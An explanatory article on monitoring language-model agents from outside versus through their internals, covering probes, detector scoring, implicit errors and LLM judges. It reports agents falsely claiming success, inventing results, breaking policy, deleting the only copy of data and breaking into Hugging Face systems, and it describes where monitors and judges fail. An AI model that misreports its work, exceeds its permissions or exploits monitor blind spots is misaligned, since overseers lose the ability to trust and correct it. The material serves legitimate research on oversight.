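# Monitoring language model agents from outside versus interpreting their internals

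## What can someone watching an AI agent see?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its situation, chooses an action such as clicking a link or running some code, sees the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. People use agents to search the web, write software and process records, often with nobody watching each step. Some of an agent's mistakes leave an obvious sign, such as a crash or an error message. In other cases, the run ends normally and the closing message reports success, although the work is wrong or the reasoning behind it was faulty. An *implicit error* is one that no crash, error message or admission reveals.

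Developers and researchers look for implicit errors in two ways. *Black-box monitoring* uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning where that is available. *White-box monitoring* also uses the numbers that the model computes internally while it works, with tools from interpretability, the study of the insides of neural networks. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, its outputs and "other available evidence". The amount of evidence available depends a good deal on who is monitoring the agent.

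### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, which is ordinary computer code that builds each prompt, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, tracks the state of the task and calls the model again.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, as a web agent on live sites. At each step, their harness gave the model the task, a simplified text version of the current page and a list of the actions the page allowed. The prompt asked for two lines, one short sentence of reasoning and one action from the list. The harness then moved to the next page and prompted the model again, up to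 ten times per task. From the second step on, the prompt also included a record of up to three earlier steps, so someone who reads the whole run afterwards may see more of its history than the agent did.

One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, an American used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Clicking the "Shop" link at the top of the page would have been valid. A few lines of code can catch this error by comparing the action with the list.

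Suppose the agent had clicked "Shop" instead. An imagined continuation contains a mistake that is harder to catch:

| Step | Page in the prompt | Written reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page | The cars for sale should be under "Shop". | Click "Shop" | The full inventory loads |
| 2 | Full inventory | I should narrow this to the Tesla Model 3. | Click the "Model 3" filter | A list of Model 3s from several years |
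| 3 | Filtered list | The first car fits the request. | Click the first car | The page of a 2021 Model 3 |
| 4 | Page of a 2021 Model 3 | I have found the car. | Finish | The user receives a link and the message that this is a 2022 Model 3 |

A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and final reply. In this trajectory, every action is valid and nothing crashes, but the agent never sets the year.

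### Six levels of access

The user of this agent normally gets the final reply and little else. The reply is fluent and specific, and nothing in its wording reveals the error, so the user has to open the link and read the page to find it.

The actions and tool results come next. Whoever runs the harness, usually the business that deploys the agent, has them because its own code carries out the actions. It can plainly see that the page text returned at step 3 contains the year 2021 and that no action in the run sets a year.

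The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, also shows the reasons the agent gives for its actions. For example, "The first car fits the request" suggests that the agent made an assumption without checking it, whereas a broken filter could also have explained the actions alone. Developers can read their own models' chains of thought, but outsiders depend on what the developer releases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compared the company's models with three outside ones "that give access to full CoT" (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking), which implies that some models don't. The paper also found that monitors limited to actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought.

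Everything described so far counts as black-box. A person or another language model can read it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models now commonly review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both.

Token probabilities fall between a model's visible output and its internals. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every candidate. An observer with a log of these probabilities could tell whether the "2022" in the final reply was close to certain or only slightly more likely than "2021". Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for the most likely candidates, while others return none. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class access to these probabilities as grey-box access,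 meaning a limited view of a system's inner workings.

The last two levels are the activations and the weights. *Weights* are the fixed numbers that training produced. *Activations* are the temporary numbers the model computes with those weights when it processes a particular text. A monitoring method that reads activations is usually called white-box. Someone who holds the weights can also feed a saved transcript back through the model to recompute its activations, alter those activations partway through, or retrain the model. Anybody can do this with a downloadable model such as Qwen2.5-7B, but normally only the developer can do it with a closed model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists classifiers that read activations as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model that reviews runs and an agent that investigates them.

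According to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had, as of January 2024, relied on black-box access plus some documentation. They also describe a compromise they call de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a system but cannot copy its weights.

An auditor with black-box access can at least ask the model new questions, but a monitor often has only the record of a single run. Investigators can be similarly limited. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated using about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Transcripts are easy to keep, but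 activations are lost unless someone saves them during the run or still has the model to recompute them.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers* (Qwen2.5-7B has 28). In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

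A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds something to it. If *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the vector for one token after layer ℓ, and *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the computation that layer ℓ performs, then

*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + *F*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>).

The vector after the last layer is thus the token's starting vector plus everything the layers added. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and van Duijn and colleagues liken it to a communication channel that each layer reads from and writes to. Its value at a given layer and token is the activation vector that white-box methods most often use. The model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

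Written reasoning is worth monitoring partly because of this architecture. Inside the network, information moves from lower layers to higher ones. Attention can carry it across from earlier tokens, but never back down the layers, so a result at the top layer can re-enter at the bottom only as a written token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to go through text, which is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, treats the chain of thought as a model's working memory. Shorter reasoning, which may well include choosing the first car on a list, can stay entirely inside the activations.

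The individual numbers in an activation vector seldom mean anything by themselves, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore work with *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts, such as "this text is about cars". Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation vector and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products. A model can hold more features than its vectors have entries by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another, which is called *superposition*. This causes some interference between features, which makes them harder to tell apart.

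A *circuit* is a group of connected components that carry out a recognisable computation. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the task contains "Tesla Model 3" and the model has just written "Tesla" again, an attention head in an early layer has already added information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Model" records that "Tesla" came before it. A head in a later layer matches the new "Tesla" to that information in the vector for "Model" and raises the probability of "Model" as the next token.

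### A verdict and an explanation

People often call any use of activations "interpretability", which blurs an important difference. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes in an activation vector and gives out a verdict. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the activation vector and researchers fit the numbers *w* and *b* to labelled examples. A high score might mean that the coming action is probably invalid. *Mechanistic interpretability* has a more ambitious aim: it tries to explain the model's behaviour by the features and circuits that cause it. For the invented search box, a mechanistic explanation would identify the components that read the list of allowed actions and the ones that favoured "search" regardless, and it would show how the second group prevailed.

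A probe can work well without any such account. Aghzal and colleagues trained one on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it separated invented actions from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.80 (a measure defined below). An operator could use that as a warning, but it doesn't show what in the page or the earlier steps led the model to invent an action. More generally, a layer may contain information that the model never uses for its output, a problem Van Duijn and colleagues call the "causal gap". In the imagined run, a probe might well find "2021" in the activations at step 4 even if that information didn't influence the reply.

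One way to narrow the gap is *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs. If the behaviour changes, the direction has some causal role. Aghzal and colleagues steered along a probe's direction and, in their best setting, corrected most of the invented actions. They still conclude that their tools "cannot explain how that decision is made". Steering showed that the direction mattered at one point in the network, but not which components or parts of the prompt had produced it. Someone who only wants to stop a bad action may not need that explanation, but it matters more to someone who has to judge whether the same probe will work on another website or with a different prompt.

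### Scoring a detector

A probe and an outside monitor can both score how suspicious each case is, so the same measures apply to both. For example, a detector might score ten runs of the used-car agent, four faulty and six sound. It gives the faulty runs 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the sound runs 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

To act on these scores, the operator sets a threshold and flags every run above it. *Recall* is the share of faulty runs that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both:

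| Threshold | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% |

*AUROC*, which some papers shorten to AUC, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Four faulty and six sound runs make 24 pairs. The faulty runs at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all six sound runs, the one at 0.6 outscores five, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. That is 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. The full name is area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because AUROC also equals the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate for every possible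 threshold.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would choose. If false alarms are a serious problem, as they tend to be when faulty runs are much rarer than four in ten, the operator needs a high threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 this detector misses half the faults. Small tests also can't measure low false-positive rates precisely. With six sound runs, the lowest rate above zero is one in six. An AUROC for single actions is also not directly comparable with one for whole runs. Aghzal and colleagues report 0.80 for single actions, while an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to read a trajectory and decide whether something went wrong, often scores a whole run.

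## Which errors leave no visible sign?

To calculate recall or AUROC, researchers have to know which runs were faulty. *Explicit errors* are easy to identify because they produce signs that ordinary software recognises, such as a crash, a failed test or an error code. *Implicit errors* produce no such signs, so a program that only counts those signs will record the faulty run as a success.

Whether a faulty tool call returns an error also affects what the agent tells the user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool call go wrong. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result, in 78.1% of runs, and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3%. When the tool returned only part of the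 data and no error, the share of wrong or unsupported answers rose to 38.3%. A second experiment varied only what the faulty call returned. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% with a plain denial, although the gap was small for the weakest model.

In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows". The real total was $48,750, and the tool had returned only half the rows. The agent added those rows correctly, so its reply matches the tool result, and the error can be found only by checking the original file.

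### Six classes of implicit error

The kind of error determines what a monitor needs to see. The table lists six kinds, with examples from variations on the used-car search described earlier. The kinds overlap, and the original run falls into the first three.

| Class | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| False report of success | The reply confirms a test drive that nobody booked | The trajectory, if the booking step is missing; the dealer's records, if the site only appeared to accept the booking |
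| Belief that conflicts with evidence in the run | The agent treats the car as a 2022 model although the page shows 2021 | The trajectory; the written reasoning may also state the belief |
| Omitted requirement | The agent never sets the year | The trajectory, by comparing the instructions with the actions; the outside world, if nothing in the run measured the required property |
| Invented page element or tool result | The agent quotes a mileage that appeared on no page | The trajectory, if it includes the full tool results |
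| Right answer from wrong reasoning | The agent takes the first car without checking, and it happens to be a 2022 model | The written reasoning, or the missing check in the trajectory; the reply itself is correct |
| Decision without a written reason | Two cars fit equally well, and the agent picks one without comment | Possibly only the activations |

As in the used-car run, the final reply alone rarely reveals any of these errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, though the database had no record of this.

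Invented results are easier to detect if someone can look for the step that should have produced them. In a case from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), one agent told its supervising agent that it had done a comprehensive search, and the supervisor repeated the findings as if it had confirmed them. The visible log contained no tool calls by the first agent. A missing call proves that results were invented only if the log is complete, and a log of several agents may leave out some of their work.

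### Evidence the agent already has

An outside monitor should be well placed to catch a belief that conflicts with the run's own evidence, because it can read the same text as the agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how often such evidence exists in failed runs from two public collections, in which teams of language-model agents answered research questions or wrote software. An instance of the language model Claude read each log in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It had to identify the earliest fault that led to the final failure and the step where it occurred. It also had to record whether anything contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the faulty output became final or the run ended. Other fields covered what the agents did with that evidence and whether any response removed the fault.

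The study covers 95 failed runs from six systems. In 68 of them (72%), contradicting evidence appeared before the symptom, and agents acted on it in 7 of those runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. For example, an agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

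Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the fault, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck in a similar way.

The sample contains only failures, which makes that last result less striking. If an agent had fully repaired the fault, the run would probably have succeeded and never entered the study. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on a different set of tasks, in which coding agents worked through a command line. Human annotators decided every label. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about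 as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures before recovery became impossible. A monitor that flagged every run with a visible error signal would therefore raise many false alarms. It would probably do better to check whether the agent changed course after the signal.

The 72% figure also needs caution because Claude made every judgement while looking for the cause of a known failure, and contradictions are easier to find in hindsight. Wang and colleagues have no figure for how often Claude and human annotators agree on the use of evidence. In 88 of the runs, they compared where Claude placed the fault with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. They were not aiming for exact agreement, since an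 early false belief can lead to a decisive mistake several steps later. Claude also judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the 95 runs, but nobody has rerun the agents with such a reviewer.

The choice of benchmark also limits the results, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The results therefore don't cover cases where an agent has already sent a payment or changed a customer's record. Some of the failures also had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In 25 of one system's 58 runs in the larger collection, no agent wrote the final answer. A content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the harness printed an answer anyway. Neither the agents' written reasoning nor their activations would explain that answer, but the log records the crash.

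Where a monitor looks in the log matters too. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error typically came at step 7, while the first visible sign of failure came around step 16. A monitor may find no sign of failure even at the end of the log. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used human labels for each step and found that in 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own.

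### Evidence outside the run

Sometimes the log contains no contradiction for a monitor to find. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent tried to enter a code repository's folder before building a website there. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output as success. It built the site in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared 21 steps later. Printing the current folder would have exposed the mistake at once.

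An agent can run into the same problem when it requests data from an online service through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a test of 15 public research APIs using requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven of the APIs handled at least one mistake by ignoring part of the request and returning a normal response with a success code. In the worst case, the resulting count was 691 times too large.

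Such a response shows no sign of the fault, but extra queries can reveal it. Suppose a catalogue has 150 human tissue samples and the agent queries the API for the number that come from the liver. If the API ignores the liver filter, it returns 150. The harness can then request the number of human samples that do *not* come from the liver. The two counts should add up to 150, but if the API ignores the filter again, they add up to 300.

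Dip and colleagues tested seven openly available models on APIs with deliberate faults of this kind. With no safeguard, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. An LLM judge that could block answers reduced this only to 70.8% when it lacked the results of the extra queries. With those results, the same judge reduced wrong answers to 6.1%, mostly because the agents then answered that they could not determine the count. When the judge could only advise, agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it had flagged.

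These figures measure how much a monitor gains from outside evidence when a fault occurs, not how often agents encounter such faults. The 11 out of 15 figure covers API responses to mistakes that the researchers chose. With correct documentation, the unguarded agents answered 92.1% of the questions on real APIs correctly.

Software tests also supply outside evidence, but only about the properties they cover. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent frameworks on tasks that required secure Python code. They checked each result at four levels:

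- whether the code was valid Python;
- whether it passed the available functional checks, including tests;
- whether a security scanner found a serious weakness;
- whether it combined user input with dangerous operations in a way that an attacker might exploit.

A failure at either of the first two levels counted as explicit. If the code passed both and then failed a later one, a researcher reviewed it by hand as a possible silent failure. The team identified 252 candidates from 1,030 valid traces and confirmed 170 of them.

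In 82 of the confirmed cases (48.2%), the agent left out a necessary security measure. One task involved code that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests contained only harmless inputs, so the code passed. In another 52 cases the agent introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a defence that was incomplete or easy to get around. Some frameworks had a second agent as a reviewer, but it rarely flagged the problem.

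The 170 cases do not give a failure rate for coding agents in general. The researchers chose some tasks specifically to fill gaps in their categories, and every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. The cases are also not independent, since 107 of them come from only 26 tasks where at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness. The scanner can miss vulnerabilities, so the true number in these traces may be higher. Whatever model writes the code, tests with only harmless inputs can't reveal how it behaves under attack.

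A fault can also begin in one part of a system and reach the user through another. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant system in daily use that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while all the automated checks reported a healthy system. In four of them, the system turned the fault into believable but false text. Wu calls this *fail-plausible*.

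One such incident began with a malformed character in a text the system had collected. The character caused a request to a language model to fail, and a script saved the error messages in a file meant for research findings. A later step prompted a model to look for themes in that file. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. The digest showed no sign of the original fault, but the error messages were in the model's prompt, so a monitor that read the prompt could have found them.

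According to Wu, a person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests. This comparison is partly circular, because a fault that the tests caught in time would not have counted as silent. The longest incident, a failure to save backups, lasted 60 days. The operating system was blocking the backup and some of the tools meant to diagnose the failure. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

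Wu designed and owns the system, and classified the incidents with help from an AI assistant but without independent annotators. A study of one system can show that a type of failure occurs and trace its cause in detail, which is hard to do with a benchmark. The same chain of events could happen wherever software passes unchecked text to a language model. But Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply to other systems, and a system that never summarises its own data for a user might have no incidents like the invented crisis.

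### Correct results and unwritten reasons

Checking an agent's answer does little to expose a faulty process when the answer is correct. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes web-search agents that reached the right answer from what the model already knew, without finding pages to support it. These runs would pass a check against an answer key, but their trajectories show that the support is missing. Missing support matters to anyone who wants to rely on the same agent for a question whose answer the model doesn't know.

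Agents use evidence poorly so often that seeing it in a particular run does little to predict whether that run will fail. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on science tasks and had a language model annotate the reasoning. In 68% of the annotated traces, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. The share was 82% for routine procedures, where agents generally did well, and 60% for harder tasks that required them to test hypotheses.

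A correct result can also hide a breach of the rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48. Some violations matter little, such as sending a message and a tool call at the same time when the instructions forbid it. More serious cases include airline agents in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) that offered compensation the company's policy did not allow. In a run described by Rahman and colleagues, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored its task as solved. To catch these errors, a monitor needs the agent's actions as well as the result, along with the relevant rules or information about what the deleted files contained.

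When an agent doesn't write down its reason for a decision, an observer has less to examine. If two cars fit a request equally well, the agent may pick the first one on the page or favour a particular dealer, and the text of the run may look the same in both cases. That hardly matters for one purchase, but it would matter if an agent were choosing between job applicants. An observer could look for a pattern across many decisions, but the reason for any single one may exist only in the activations, and perhaps not in a form that current tools can identify. The studies described here can't show how common such cases are, because their annotators worked from logs and outputs. They could count a bad reason that was never written down only if it led to a visible mistake.

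## How do monitors judge an agent by its actions?

An agent's harness logs every action and tool result, even when the agent doesn't write down its reasons. Without needing the agent's chain of thought, an operator can check that log against fixed rules, compare it statistically with logs from other runs, run the agent again to see whether it does the same thing, or ask a language model to judge the log.

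### Rules and loop detectors

The simplest monitors are a few lines of ordinary code. Many of them look for loops, in which an agent repeats itself without making progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a limit on the number of steps, a check for repeated tool calls, and a check that something has changed over the last few steps. To find repeated calls, the harness turns each tool name and its arguments into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of recent calls. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the last 20 fingerprints, which is enough to catch a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after they saw agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist.

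An agent stuck in a loop often fails in a way the operator can see without a detector. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix bugs and tested a detector that flags any sequence of three commands that repeats at least three times. It flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five bugs for which the model never submitted a fix, with no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5, but the operator could already see that no fix had been submitted. Runs tended to be short when an agent kept submitting fixes that failed.

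Other rules check whether the agent followed a procedure. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the order is eligible, and then refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person. A script produced correct runs, and Mohammadi made faulty ones by changing a single step. The test set had 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. The eight rules included checks that the refund matched the authorised amount and that the values in each tool call came from the request or an earlier result.

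| Fault | Does the final reply change? | Caught by the eight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0 of 50 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 50 of 50 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 50 of 50 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 50 of 50 |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 50 of 50 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0 of 50 |

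The rules missed the repeated lookup because none of them required the full sequence of tools, and they missed the promise because none of them checked the reply. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the full sequence, and it caught all 50 repeated lookups. But when a language model, rather than the script, ran the desk, the new rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checks had passed. A real agent can probably depart from the expected sequence in many harmless ways.

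### Runs that look unusual

If nobody can write down the rules, a monitor can learn what ordinary runs look like and flag runs that differ. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried this on a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They reduced each run to 16 features, such as the number of steps, the number of tools and the time taken. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, learned from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs and classified 98.0% and 94.8% of new runs correctly for the two assistants, respectively. SVDD, which learns only from normal runs and draws a boundary around them, reached 96.5% and 89.6%.

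These figures depend heavily on what counted as an anomaly. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it contained a logged error, left the path that an expert had laid down, or used any agent or tool more than once. The numbers of tools and steps were among the classifiers' most important features, so the classifiers were partly recovering the labelling rule. A second web search is often sensible but would make a run anomalous under this rule, and none of the three criteria tests whether the final answer was right. On the stock-market system, XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to be short and to take a wrong path without repeating a call or causing an error, which makes them the closest to a true silent failure.

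Run length alone is a surprisingly strong detector of failure, so more elaborate methods should have to beat it. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested detectors on 660 simulated customer-service runs, where most failures involved the agent giving up early. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a cycle detector, since an agent can give up without repeating itself. But length isn't dependable. Transcript length reached 0.74 on airline tasks but only 0.46 on retail tasks, slightly worse than guessing, because failed retail runs were a little shorter than successful ones. A detector that used the agent's activations reached 0.79 overall and did about equally well in both settings.

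### Running the agent again

Comparing repeated runs of an agent can alert an operator to random mistakes, because the runs will tend to disagree. Mehta's experiment shows why this check can fail. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each tried to fix 50 real bugs from Python projects, five times per bug. A fix counted as working if it passed the project's tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, and 44% of the fixes passed.

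All five of GPT-5's fixes failed on 19 of the 50 bugs. If every run had failed independently at the overall rate of 56%, this would have happened on about three bugs (0.56⁵ × 50 ≈ 2.8). All five of Llama 4's fixes failed on 33 bugs. Some bugs are harder than others, so failures should cluster somewhat, but an operator who sees five finished runs can't tell a hard bug from an easy one.

The agents also tended to repeat the same wrong idea. In one bug, a program silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Claude misread the request and, in all five runs, kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the request in the same way, and all five of its fixes also failed. A monitor that looked for agreement would have found it among each model's runs and even between the two models,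 which come from different companies.

Mehta also found that, for the bugs GPT-5 always got wrong, the text of its fixes overlapped by 0.27 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. That baseline is easy to exceed, because any two fixes for one bug are likely to touch the same code. Disagreement between fixes isn't a reliable warning either, because a bug can have several correct fixes. Across all 50 bugs, Claude's fixes resembled one another least, yet Claude solved the largest share (65%).

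Running a second model would sometimes help. For sixteen bugs, only one of the four models produced five failing fixes, but for another eight bugs, no model produced a working fix in any run. More runs of the same model also help if something outside the agent can identify the correct one. Counting a bug as solved if any of three fixes passes the tests raises GPT-5's success rate from 44% to 58%, but a monitor that has those tests doesn't need to compare runs. Running an agent again is safe only where its actions have no lasting effect, because an agent that sends payments, for example, would send them twice.

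### Judging the reply or the steps

An LLM judge can work without a list of rules or a second run. Some judges receive only the user's request and the agent's final reply, while others receive every step. Four of Mohammadi's six faults leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that receives only the request and reply can't detect them. Yet when Mohammadi gave the requests and replies to Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those faults, depending on the type.

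Each faulty run came from a clean one with exactly the same request and reply, and the judge flagged the clean runs just as often, so this recall doesn't show that it detected the faults. Its flags depended on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund, and none of 50 clean runs in which the agent had correctly passed certain other cases to a person.

*Paired discrimination* corrects for this. It is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, minus the share of their clean counterparts that it flags. For *n* pairs,

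Δ = (flagged faulty runs − flagged clean counterparts) / *n*.

Suppose two judges each examine five pairs:

| Pair | Judge A: faulty run | Judge A: clean run | Judge B: faulty run | Judge B: clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| 2 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both judges have a recall of 60%. Judge A's paired discrimination is (3 − 3)/5 = 0, so the faults made no difference to its verdicts. Judge B's is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall and a paired discrimination of 0. One of Mohammadi's judges, the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

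When Qwen2.5-14B was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs whose replies were unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then varied the input and the instruction separately. When the judge was given every step but told to assess only the reply, paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69, and the judge caught 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. When it was told to check each step but given only the reply, paired discrimination returned to roughly 0.

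The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. It caught 9 of the 50 invented promises, and eight of those used the same sentence about a voucher. In one run, the agent claimed in its reply to have "cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared anywhere. The judge checked the six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts didn't help. In 32 of the 42 runs with a promise that the vote missed, the judge hadn't flagged the run in any of its three verdicts, so repeated judging has the same problem as repeated runs.

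Finding no false alarms in 100 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of all runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be correct. The faults were also artificial. When Qwen2.5-14B itself ran the desk for 60 cases, the rules and an outcome check found 13 bad runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge caught 6 of them and flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. The reply-only judge caught 11 but flagged 18 of the other 47. The sample is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but the perfect scores on scripted faults clearly didn't carry over to these runs.

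### Confident closing messages

Judges have particular trouble when an agent falsely reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judge models with five prompts on customer-service runs, where the final state of a database showed whether the agent had succeeded. The best combination, which used a prompt that left out the agent's closing message, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 at telling false reports of success from true ones. When the judges saw that message, confident wording raised their ratings of how complete the task was, whether or not the agent had succeeded. They were more likely to flag an agent that admitted failure than one that falsely claimed success.

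Telling the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn didn't help, in contrast to Mohammadi's result. Mohammadi's judge compared six short steps with a written procedure, which is probably easier than judging whether a free-form conversation led to the right database change. Even providing the benchmark's full task specification didn't raise the best score, so missing information wasn't the only problem.

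A much simpler detector, which used no language model, did better. It counted words and pairs of words in the agent's text and learned from labelled examples which ones went with false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When the detector and the best judge each flagged 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%, though half of the detector's flags were false alarms. On a second benchmark, in which coding agents operated personal apps, a classifier that used only the sequence of software calls scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54. That benchmark contributed only failed runs, so the test was to separate false claims of success from admitted failures. Operators can already see when an agent admits failure, so the 0.83 on the first benchmark is more relevant in practice.

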